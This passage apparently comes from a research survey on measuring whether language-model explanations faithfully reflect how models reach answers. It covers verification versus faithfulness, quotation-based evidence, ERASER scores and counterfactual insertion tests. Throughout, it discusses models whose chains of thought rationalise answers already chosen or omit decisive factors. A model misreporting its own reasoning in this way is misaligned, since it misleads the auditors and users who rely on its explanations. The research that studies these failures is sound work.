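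Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal provides evidence for the decision. The predictor decides from the full text, the selector picks some words, and the system verifies that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the highlight contains everything the predictor considered, so the explanation is openly incomplete. But this doesn't solve the problem of the Iran review. If "disappointed" alone is enough to produce "negative", it passes verification, and the reader still doesn't learn about "Iran".

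Later authors have kept the short definition but often changed the claims that accompany it. Sun repeats it almost unchanged, and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies with different assumptions. Elbakian and Carton say that an explanation should be "coupled with" the prediction, which turns a question about accuracy into one about how the system produces its text. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with arguing that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline was that researchers should evaluate it that way, which doesn't establish that they can.

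*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) takes up the idea of grading single cases by having experts annotate individual chains of thought. It distinguishes steps that rationalise an answer the model had already chosen from steps with no causal connection to the question or the answer. An expert can often see that a step doesn't support the conclusion, but it is much harder to tell from the text whether the model had chosen its answer before writing that step. The 2020 guidelines warn against this kind of judgement.

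## The case that a checkable explanation is enough

A reviewer who only wants to know whether one answer is right may not care how the model found it. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) consider advised decisions, in which an AI system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. They argue that an explanation improves such decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to this.

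### Mazes and certificates

In their main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system tells her that it does. If the system gives no explanation, she can trust it, ignore it, or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it, and if it crosses no walls, she knows the answer is right.

How the system arrived at "yes" does not matter. It may have searched every corridor, or it may have guessed from the look of the maze and left a separate program to draw the path. In the second case the path would be an unfaithful account of the guess, but it would still prove that the maze has a path, because the person can check the drawing against the walls. Fok and Weld see a parallel in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often solve problems by quick intuition and work out a justification afterwards.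 Such a justification can be sound even though it misreports how the person found the answer.

They compare the path to what computer scientists call a certificate, a piece of information that makes a solution quick to check. Their example is a network of points joined by lines, where the task is to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A network of 20 points has 3²⁰ possible colourings, about 3.5 billion, and every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. But if someone supplies a finished colouring, a checker only has to compare the two ends of each line, which for 40 lines means 40 comparisons. The checker needs no information about who produced the colouring or how. (The likeness is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly. For a person, though, tracing a path is much less work than finding one.)

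When a person can easily check a system's answers, the two together can be more accurate than either alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance. Let *m* be the probability that the system is right and *h* the probability that the person is right when she works alone. If she can always tell whether the system is right, she accepts its correct answers and solves the remaining cases herself, so the pair is right with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*. In one of their illustrations, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly works with a system that classifies 10% correctly, and the pair reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. A system at 80% and a person at 60% would reach 92%, provided that the cases the system gets wrong are no harder for her than the others.

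The maze also shows the limits of this kind of checking. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the maze may still have a valid path. When the system answers "no", it has no path to draw. It could mark an unbroken line of wall separating the entrance from the exit, but that is a different kind of explanation, and many tasks have no equivalent.

Fok and Weld also imagine a person trying to find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect that a path to the recommended exit wouldn't help, because the person would still have to measure the way to the other two, but that the shortest paths to all three would. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path really is the shortest, so where the explanation came from would start to matter again.

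### Explanations that describe the model

Most explanations in this field describe the model's process but give the user little help in checking the answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two systems that highlight text. One answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace, which is enough to confirm the answer. The other labels a film review "positive" and highlights the praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The second highlight may accurately show what influenced the model, but a reader who checks only the highlighted words will still accept a wrong label.

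Faithful explanations can fail to help the decision-maker in other ways too. A large linear model's numerical weights describe it exactly, but nobody could use them to check an answer. A model may also reach a correct answer for a bad reason. A person who notices the bad reason may then reject the answer, and even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation sometimes exposes an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung on the scan, but they think such cases are rare.

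Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation shows what a model computes. They add that even if the model's predictions are also reliable, scientists need outside evidence before concluding that nature works the same way.

These points challenge the argument from judges and physicians, who cannot look up the answer and seemed to have only a faithful explanation left to check. Fok and Weld reviewed studies on pretrial detention, reoffending and the treatment of sepsis, and found none in which explanations made people more accurate than both the system alone and people working without it. They also cite two studies in which models simple enough for people to inspect improved decisions no more than opaque models with approximate explanations. So even if a faithful explanation is the only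 thing a judge can examine, it may not make her predictions more accurate.

A judge owes a defendant more than accuracy, however. If a prediction rests on a forbidden ground such as ethnic origin, she may have to disregard it even if it is statistically sound, and she could learn of that ground only from a faithful explanation. Fok and Weld accept that fairness and transparency can matter more than accuracy in some settings, but their theory doesn't cover them.

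### Twenty-nine results in a table

The main evidence for the theory is a table of 29 entries from earlier user studies. For each entry, Fok and Weld record whether the explanations enabled verification and whether the people and the system together outperformed either one alone.

| Explanations enabled verification? | No gain over both | Gain, but also without explanations | Clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
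| No | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The five clear gains come from studies of trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For the three entries in the middle column, people also beat both baselines when they saw only the system's recommendation and confidence score, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

The two columns match perfectly, which is a reason to ask how Fok and Weld filled them in. Their paper doesn't describe a coding procedure. It mentions no written rule for deciding what enables verification, and no second coder who judged the explanations without knowing the results. They also say that verification is a matter of degree, but the table allows only a yes or a no, so they had room to choose how to classify borderline cases.

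Fok and Weld's coding of two studies shows how much room there is for judgement. Parrish and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues both gave people written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld code the first study, which found no gain, as not enabling verification, and the second, which found one, as enabling it. The rationales in the second study were interactive, which may well have made them easier to check. But anyone could pick out a difference like that after seeing the results. A better test would show the tasks and explanations to raters who don't know the results, and then compare their judgements with the results.

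The table also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. The five successes all involve questions whose answers can be found, while many of the failures involve forecasts of prices, incomes or crimes. People may do well on questions with findable answers for several reasons, and checkable explanations may be only one of them. The cleanest comparison would keep the task constant and vary only whether the explanation is checkable, as in the proposed test of one path against three.

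The theory also has support from outside the table. Psychologists who study groups have long distinguished problems with a demonstrable solution, such as mathematical puzzles, from matters of judgement. Fok and Weld cite work by Laughlin and Ellis, who found that a group solves a demonstrable problem if a single member has the answer, because that member can show the others that it is right. How the member reached the answer doesn't matter. On matters of judgement, such as whether to grant a loan, there may be no way to show that an answer is right.

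### One decision at a time

Fok and Weld restrict the claim about faithfulness to "a single isolated decision". They grant that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system is good at, and may well be useful for debugging, regulatory audits, and predicting whether a model will work on new kinds of cases.

Elbakian and Carton disagree with Fok and Weld less than they appear to. They cite Fok and Weld for the statement that verification is a major goal of explanation, then write that verification requires faithful explanations, which is close to the opposite of what Fok and Weld hold. But the two pairs are mostly discussing different tasks. Fok and Weld write about a decision-maker who is verifying the answer, and they exempt from their argument an auditor who looks for bias or spurious evidence, who is verifying the reasoning instead. The two pairs still disagree about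 an auditor who looks for plain mistakes in individual decisions, and there Fok and Weld seem to be right whenever she can check the explanation against something other than the model.

In daily work, judging single decisions is hard to separate from judging the system, because someone who makes 200 decisions with the same system forms an opinion of it. Suppose a recruiter has confirmed 50 times that a rejected applicant really had no licence. All 50 checks were correct, but she may also have come to believe that the system's decisions depend on licences and little else. She will then be slow to question it when it rejects someone who has one. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be harmless in each decision and still mislead her about the next.

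### Correct quotations and correct answers

Elbakian and Carton reach a position close to Fok and Weld's. They study external faithfulness, which is whether a correct explanation indicates a correct prediction, rather than internal faithfulness, which is what an explanation reveals about the model's prediction. The name "external faithfulness" can be confusing, because an explanation can have this property without describing the model at all. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's heat-map, which marked punctuation whenever the answer was wrong, would have perfect external faithfulness.

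Elbakian and Carton test the idea with quotations. They took 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer:

- SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts that support them, contradict them, or contain no information about them.
- MultiRC has reading-comprehension questions with candidate answers to mark true or false.
- WikiAttack has comments by Wikipedia editors, some of them personal attacks.
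- Evidence Inference asks which of two treatments worked better according to a scientific article.
- HealthFC has health claims to judge against clinical trials or reviews.

The researchers prompted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, to quote the evidence and then give a label. They then compared the quotations with the human markings.

They score the overlap with F1. Precision is the share of the quoted text that people also marked, and recall is the share of the marked text that the model quoted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If people marked four sentences and the model quoted five, three of which match, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 0.67.

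| GPT-4 | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Recall, wrong answers | Precision, wrong answers | Number of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 50 |
| WikiAttack | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 77 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 20 |
| MultiRC | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 41 |
| HealthFC | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55 |

The gap between right and wrong answers is very large on SciFact and WikiAttack, which looks like strong support for external faithfulness. The gap is modest on MultiRC and too small to be statistically significant on HealthFC.

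The two very large gaps are probably partly an effect of the scoring, because on some items the evidence score only reflects whether the label was right. An abstract with no information about a claim may have no evidence for people to mark, and in WikiAttack people marked passages only in comments they considered attacks. If GPT-4 correctly labels an item that has no marked passages and quotes nothing, its evidence matches the human markings perfectly. If it wrongly labels a comment an attack, it will quote text that can't match any marking, and its F1 will be zero.

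The averages for wrong answers fit this suspicion. Without this explanation, a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.12 would mean that GPT-4 found most of the human evidence but included several times as much irrelevant text, even though its precision on right answers was 0.84. A scorer can count recall as perfect on an item with nothing to find, because the model missed nothing. If 30 of the 50 wrong SciFact answers were of this kind, the other 20 would need to average a recall of only 0.38, a precision of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.28 to produce the published figures.

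Elbakian and Carton attribute 30 of those 50 errors to "confounding evidence", meaning that the model had found the human evidence along with other text, and answered correctly once the prompt supplied the human evidence. Items without human evidence would tend to fall into this class automatically, because the model has no human evidence to miss and an empty evidence field in the prompt almost reveals the label "no information". They state no rule for scoring such items, so this is an inference from the averages. They could check it by recalculating the gap using only items that have human evidence.

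The best support for their idea therefore comes from Evidence Inference and MultiRC, where the gaps are smaller. But the Evidence Inference result covers only 179 of the 300 items, because GPT-4 returned no valid quotation for the other 40%, and 20 of those 179 had wrong answers. The failure rate was 15% on HealthFC and 2% or less on the other three datasets. Elbakian and Carton suspect that the length of the articles caused the failures. That would be a problem, because a reviewer gains most from a quotation when the document is too long to read.

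Gemini's results are hard to use because some of its F1 scores are inconsistent with its recall and precision. On Evidence Inference, its F1 for right answers is 0.83, but its recall and precision are 0.61 and 0.63, and F1 can never exceed the average of the two. Some of its figures for MultiRC and HealthFC have the same defect. Its F1 on Evidence Inference is almost as high for wrong answers, at 0.81, which suggests that its quotations don't indicate whether an answer is right. However, its recall and precision drop to 0.41 and 0.39 for wrong answers.

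A reviewer also needs to know how often an answer is wrong when its evidence is poor, because she sees the evidence before she knows whether the answer is right. GPT-4 gave 253 right and 41 wrong answers on MultiRC. If it had supplied a poor quotation with 20% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, she would see about 51 poor quotations next to right answers and 16 next to wrong ones. A poor quotation would then lower the chance that the answer is right from 86% to about 75%, which might justify a second look but not a reversal.

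A quotation may also still be good evidence when it differs from what human annotators marked. Elbakian and Carton looked at 50 Evidence Inference items where GPT-4 had missed most of the marked evidence. In 38 of them, GPT-4 gave the right label both when they supplied the marked evidence and when they cut it out of the article. They infer that the article contained other usable evidence, which is likely, though the model may also have guessed or relied on its training.

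These experiments also differ from the situation of a working auditor, who has no human markings to compare the quotation with and must judge it herself. One of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table is an earlier study by Carton and two colleagues, whose title reports that feature-based explanations "Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity". The task was nearly the same as in the barbecue comment example. Those explanations highlighted words that mattered to a classifier. Quotations from a language model may work better, but Elbakian and Carton's experiments had no human reviewers and so could not test this.

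### Are prompted explanations "intrinsically unfaithful"?

Elbakian and Carton turn to external faithfulness partly because they consider internal faithfulness unattainable for explanations obtained by prompting. But these explanations can be accurate without being guaranteed to be, and if faithfulness is a matter of degree, their accuracy has to be measured for each model and task. Elbakian and Carton cite a study by Madsen and colleagues that investigated the internal faithfulness of prompted extractive explanations in three open models. There would have been nothing to investigate if such explanations were inherently unfaithful.

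Elbakian and Carton's own figures also hint at some connection between GPT-4's quotations and its decisions. When GPT-4 was right on MultiRC, its quotations overlapped substantially with the human evidence. When they removed the human evidence from the text, its accuracy fell to 66%, from 89% when it wasn't asked for an explanation. So the passages it tended to quote overlapped with passages that many of its answers depended on. These averages don't show that any particular quotation was faithful. To test that, Elbakian and Carton would have had to remove what the model itself had quoted, one item at a time. But the averages would be hard to explain if the quotations had no relation to the model's decisions.

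### People with the evidence in front of them

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026; also a chapter of Sun's thesis) tested what people do when they can check the source material themselves. The researchers chose eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". A mid-sized open language model judged each claim true or false from two documents, and the researchers picked the claims so that it got half of them wrong. The 208 participants could open both documents with a click.

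One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict with a certainty score.

In a pilot, the researchers had asked people to decide whether each claim was true. The first three participants mostly read the documents and paid little attention to the system, since they could work out the answer without it. To make the system matter, the researchers set a five-minute limit and instead asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The pilot fits Fok and Weld's theory rather well, because an explanation adds little once people can check the answer directly.

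In the main experiment, participants followed the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. If "do more research" counts as the proper response to a wrong verdict, they responded properly about 69% of the time, and the three groups differed by less than two percentage points. Participants followed wrong verdicts in 32% of cases when they saw explanations of certainty, 39% when they saw explanations of the verdict, and 36% when they saw neither. These differences were not statistically significant, but Warren and colleagues designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a smaller one.

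Explanations did change how people worked. Participants without them opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People apparently used the explanation in place of some of the reading. Across all groups, participants reported basing 68% of their decisions on the evidence. In the two groups that had real explanations, participants reported using the explanations in about 60% of their decisions.

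Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled participants to evaluate the AI's output successfully. Their design can't establish that, because it had no comparison group without the evidence. Sun reports that participants agreed with the AI less often when they used the evidence (50%) than when they didn't (64%). But participants chose when to use it, and distrust may have led them both to check and to disagree. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Lower agreement also doesn't show better judgement, since half of the verdicts were right. And with only four right and four wrong verdicts, the particular claims may account for some of the difference between 73% and 36%.

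The experiment bears indirectly on faithfulness. Every explanation of a verdict began by listing the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on it. That is a claim about the model's process, but the researchers had only prompted the model to justify its verdict. For the explanations of certainty, they first used a separate method to find passages that influenced the model, then had it write about those passages. These explanations were more closely tied to the model's computation, but participants who read them did not do clearly better, as Fok and Weld would predict. The comparison does not isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the two kinds of explanation also explained different things, and some participants found the explanations of certainty confusing.

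Easy access to the evidence seems to matter a good deal, because a checkable answer is of little use if people don't check it. Warren and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies in which an AI system supplied links to outside sources and only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them.

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, studied what explanations fact-checkers need from automated tools. They concluded that explanations should trace the model's reasoning path as well as cite specific evidence and point out uncertainty and missing information. One purpose is to let others replicate the check, and a sound series of steps from evidence to verdict would allow that whether or not the model followed it. But fact-checkers who use the same tool every day also have reason to learn how it goes wrong, and for that they need the path the model actually took.

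### What a quotation leaves out

Quotations work best for claims that a single passage can establish, such as Einstein's place of birth, and less well for claims about a whole document. In SciFact, the label "no information" means that nothing in the abstract bears on the claim, which no quotation can show. Quotations can also leave out contrary evidence. A sentence saying that a drug reduced pain after four weeks supports the answer that the drug works, but another sentence in the same document may report no difference after twelve. Warren and colleagues warn that selectively quoted evidence could be highly persuasive, and that readers may find the selective quotation harder to notice in longer documents.

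Elbakian and Carton want extractive explanations to show which evidence the model used and whether that evidence supports the label. A reader of the quoted passage can judge whether it supports the label, but not whether the model used it, and Elbakian and Carton concede that a quotation may not be "technically faithful". When they removed the human-annotated evidence from the Evidence Inference articles, GPT-4 was still right 72% of the time, compared with 89% when it had the full text and quoted from it. So GPT-4 could quote the decisive sentence for many answers that it would have given without seeing it.

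A model can also rely on unacceptable grounds when every answer a reviewer checks is correct. Imagine that the hospital's model checks nursing applications for missing documents and quotes the empty field whenever it flags one. It flags 90 of the 100 incomplete applications from people with foreign surnames, but only 30 of the 100 from people with local surnames. A reviewer who checks all 120 flags will find that every quotation is accurate and every flag is justified. The discrimination is in the 70 incomplete applications from people with local surnames that the model didn't flag. For those it answered "nothing missing", which has no passage to quote. If she also checked the unflagged applications, she would discover that the model misses more incomplete applications from one group, but she still wouldn't know whether it was responding to the surname, the address, or something else that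 differs between the groups.

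## Testing free-text explanations by changing the input

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers change the input, measure how much the answer changes, and check whether the explanation cited what made the difference. This is simplest when the explanation highlights words in the input, because researchers then know which words to change.

### Deleting the highlight, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and proposed two scores for the faithfulness of a highlight. Both start from the probability that the model gives to its own answer on the full input. Comprehensiveness is how far this probability falls when the researchers delete the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how far it falls when they delete everything else. With *h* for the highlight:

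comprehensiveness = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *x* without *h*)

sufficiency = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *h*)

Suppose a model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a film review, and the highlight is the word "terrible". Without that word the probability is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. When the model sees only "terrible", the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, since a lower score means that the highlight is more nearly sufficient.)

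The two scores can conflict. In the review that contains both "terrible" and "awful", either word is enough for the label. A highlight on "terrible" therefore gets a sufficiency near zero, which is excellent, but its comprehensiveness is also near zero, which is as bad as an irrelevant word's.

The scores can expose a highlight that is plausible but unfaithful. On the clinical trial articles of Evidence Inference, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights taken from a model's attention weights with passages people had marked. Agreement was 0.506, against 0.014 for random highlights. But average comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random highlights, so deleting the highlighted words hardly changed the model's predicted probability and, if anything, raised it slightly. This may be partly because the model was poor at the task. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their scores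 were the best available, and they described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

Neither score is easy to apply to free text. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time".

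That sentence isn't in the question, so researchers can't delete it. They could delete the words that appear in both, "hamburger" and "friends", but the reason is the outside knowledge that people enjoy eating together. The model could also have phrased the same reason as "sharing a meal is enjoyable", which has no important word in common with the question.

Sufficiency looks easier to adapt, because a model can at least receive the explanation without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with human-written explanations from two datasets, CoS-E, which contains commonsense questions, and e-SNLI, which contains natural language inference problems. They trained one copy of T5 to choose the answer given only the explanation and the answer options, and another that also received the question.

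| Accuracy with human explanations | Explanation only | Explanation and question |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E, five options | 68.6% | 80.8% |

People write explanations for readers who have the question in front of them, so an explanation can be good without determining the answer on its own. The gap is small for e-SNLI, probably because its annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is not a valid requirement for every task.

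A good sufficiency score can also mislead because of label leakage, which Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) describe in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. In natural language inference, explanations of the form "A is a B" usually accompany one label, and those of the form "A is not a B" another. A model that sees only the explanation can guess the label from whether "not" appears, whatever A and B are.

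### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same things?

The doubts about sufficiency also count against systems in which one model writes an explanation and a second predicts the answer from that explanation alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues call these pipelines, and compared them with joint models, in which a single T5 writes the label and then the explanation. They gave the explanations from both to a third model, trained to infer the correct answer from human explanations. It was right 53% of the time with the pipeline's explanations and 62% with the joint model's on the three-option questions, and 89% and 91% of the time on e-SNLI.

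The pipeline's first model was never given labels in training, which probably explains the difference. The result measures how well an explanation indicates the correct answer, so it doesn't show that the joint model's explanations are more faithful. But it suggests that the one design with some guarantee of faithfulness produces worse explanations on the questions where people most need free text. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore devised two measurements to gather evidence about joint models, which have no such guarantee.

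They call the first test robustness equivalence. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent each input word in the network. If the answer and the explanation come from closely associated mechanisms, both should break down at about the same level of noise. On the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation at a noise variance of 15. At 20, it no longer gave that answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The pattern held across the whole dataset, where accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20 and the explanations were least useful at 20.

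The other measurement is feature importance agreement. Wiegreffe and colleagues identified the words that mattered most to the label using the network's gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change to each input word would affect an output. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words throughout the dataset and retrained the model. Its explanations deteriorated more than when they masked random words. When they instead masked the words that mattered most to the explanation, the accuracy of the labels fell more than with random masking.

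I think the first of these is weak evidence, because noise in the input could degrade labels and explanations at about the same level even if the network produced them by unrelated reasoning. Feature importance agreement is more demanding. If a network labels film reviews by the director's name but cites the acting in its explanations, masking the name should spoil the labels and leave the explanations largely intact. But a network would pass if both outputs depended on the director's name and the explanation misdescribed its role. Wiegreffe and colleagues present their measurements as tests of properties that are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also report averages over whole datasets, which don't show whether to believe a particular explanation.

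### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, found a way around the problem of locating the explanation's reasons in the input. They insert a word into the input themselves, so they know exactly what to look for. If the model's answer changes, the word made a difference, and the new explanation should mention it. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test gives no information either way. (Researchers who study chains of thought insert hints at the answer in much the same way.)

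One of Atanasova and colleagues' examples comes from e-SNLI. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", meaning the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, and explains that not all men are tall. Atanasova and colleagues then change the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit". The model switches to "contradiction", which is reasonable, since the suit is black. But its explanation is now "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

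They tested four systems built on T5. Some used one model for both the answer and the explanation, and others used a separate model for each. For each item they tried 16 random insertions, each an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. They tried another 16 from an editor, a network they had trained to propose words that would change the answer. Besides e-SNLI and CoS-E, they used ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. The ranges below cover the four systems.

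| Random insertions and editor combined | Items where some insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unmentioned word | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

An item counts toward these figures if even one insertion leads to an omission, so they don't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful. Suppose a model mentions the decisive word 70% of the time, and three insertions change its answer on one item. If the three cases are independent, the chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that trying more insertions could raise the percentages, and warn against treating them as an overall estimate. The figures do show that omissions are easy to find. None of the four systems was consistently better than the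 others, although some wrote the explanation first and then used it to predict the answer.

The choice of denominator can also greatly inflate a model's faithfulness score. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that process images as well as text, and defines a score over all examples, including those where the answer didn't change, which pass automatically. If 20 of 1,000 changes to the input alter the answer and the model mentions none of the 20, it still scores 98%. The paper therefore also reports how often the model mentions the change to the input in cases where its answer changed.

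A less obvious difficulty is that the inserted word may change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues argue that the explanation should still mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer. They suspect that such cases are rare but did not investigate.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues' other test is closer to the idea of sufficiency. They build a new input from the reasons stated in an explanation and check whether the model gives the same answer as before.

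Many e-SNLI explanations follow a template, which made it possible to rebuild inputs from them automatically. In one item, the first sentence describes people standing outside a building and talking, and the second says that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model answers "neutral" and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The rebuilt input pairs "People are talking" with "They are having a chat". If the explanation were right, the model should answer "neutral" again, but it answers "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second. The model evidently treats talking as having a chat, so its original answer more likely depended on the work building, which the explanation left out.

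In ComVE, they replace the sensible sentence of the pair with the explanation and check whether the model still picks the same sentence as the one that violates common sense. They found no way to rebuild inputs for CoS-E.

The test marked between 23% and 40% of ComVE explanations as unfaithful, depending on the system. For e-SNLI, the figure is 8% to 10% in the paper's table but up to 14% in its text. The e-SNLI figure looks low partly because only 39% to 45% of the inputs could be rebuilt, and the rest were counted as passes. Based on the table, the failure rate among the rebuilt inputs would be 17% to 24%.

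### From mentions to a correlation

In a 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues identified two faults in the word-insertion test. First, a model can get a perfect score by copying the whole input into every explanation. Second, only a change in the top answer matters, so a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as irrelevant.

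To fix the second fault, they measure how far the whole set of probabilities moves, using the total variation distance. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion, the distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|

The measure runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when all the probability moves to different answers. In one example, three people ride in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to judge the sentence "The horses are scrawny". It gives "neutral" 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. When Siegel and colleagues insert "joyous" before "horses" in the description of the carriage, "neutral" falls to 4.9% and "contradiction" rises to 94.4%, while "entailment" stays at 0.1%. The measure is half the sum of the 70.1-point and 70.8-point changes, or about 0.70. The new explanation is "The horses are joyous, so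 they are not scrawny", which at least mentions the inserted word.

To fix the first fault, they calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. They call this the correlational counterfactual test. A correlation is high only if the model mentions words that had a large effect and leaves out words that had a small one. If *q* is the share of cases with a mention, it equals

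(average shift with a mention − average shift without) ÷ (standard deviation of the shifts) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

If four insertions produce shifts of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of the shifts is about 0.26. If the explanations mention the first two inserted words, the average shift is 0.6 with a mention and 0.1 without, and the correlation is 0.5 ÷ 0.26 × 0.5, or about 0.96. If they mention the first and third words instead, the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, and the correlation is about 0.19. The table is for a case where the first two insertions changed the top answer and the others didn't.

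| Words mentioned | Decisive words omitted (older test) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0% | 0.96 |
| First and third | 50% | 0.19 |
| All four | 0% | none can be calculated |

Copying everything no longer helps, because when every explanation mentions the inserted word, the mentions don't vary and can't correlate with anything.

Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They showed the models 20 worked examples with human explanations before each question. They replaced CoS-E with ECQA, which has similar five-option commonsense questions but longer explanations. The results below are for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), when it answered before explaining.

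| Llama 2 70B | Decisive words omitted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

On the older test, ECQA has the most faithful explanations of the three datasets, but its correlation is the lowest and close to zero. This is because its explanations tend to go through all five options and repeat the question each time. When Siegel and colleagues changed "fish" to "elaborate fish" in a question about where to find fish for sale, the probability of the answer "market" went from 98.1% to 98.2%, but the explanation mentioned elaborate fish five times, once for each option. An auditor who saw the word "elaborate" there would learn almost nothing about whether it affected the answer.

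Even the e-SNLI correlation of 0.411 is modest. When the model wrote its explanation before the answer, the correlation fell to 0.304 on e-SNLI and 0.038 on ECQA but rose to 0.238 on ComVE, so explaining first did not reliably improve it.

### Newer models and longer explanations

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and in these experiments it imitated human explanations. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the work to 75 models from 13 families, most of them trained to follow instructions. They also proved that a model can get a perfect score on the older test even if what it mentions is statistically independent of what affected its answers, but that the expected correlation for such a model is at most zero.

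The correlational test needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always release, so Siegel and colleagues tried a simpler version that records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation, whereas the older test accounted for 9%. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from penalising needless mentions, and little from measuring how far the probabilities shift.

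They also found a weakness in their own test. The simpler correlation depends on the two rates the hospital's auditor cared about: how often explanations mention a factor when it was decisive, and how often they mention it when it wasn't. But it also depends on the share of insertions that were decisive, which has more to do with which words the researchers inserted than with the explanations. For Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, only 1.4% of the insertions on ComVE changed the answer. The researchers' formula gives these correlations for two imaginary models.

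| | Mention rate when decisive | Mention rate otherwise | Correlation if 50% are decisive | Correlation if 1.4% are decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise model | 80% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Wordy model | 95% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.22 |

When decisive words are rare, needless mentions lower the correlation much more than omissions do, so short explanations score better. This is the wrong bias for an auditor who wants to clear a decision.

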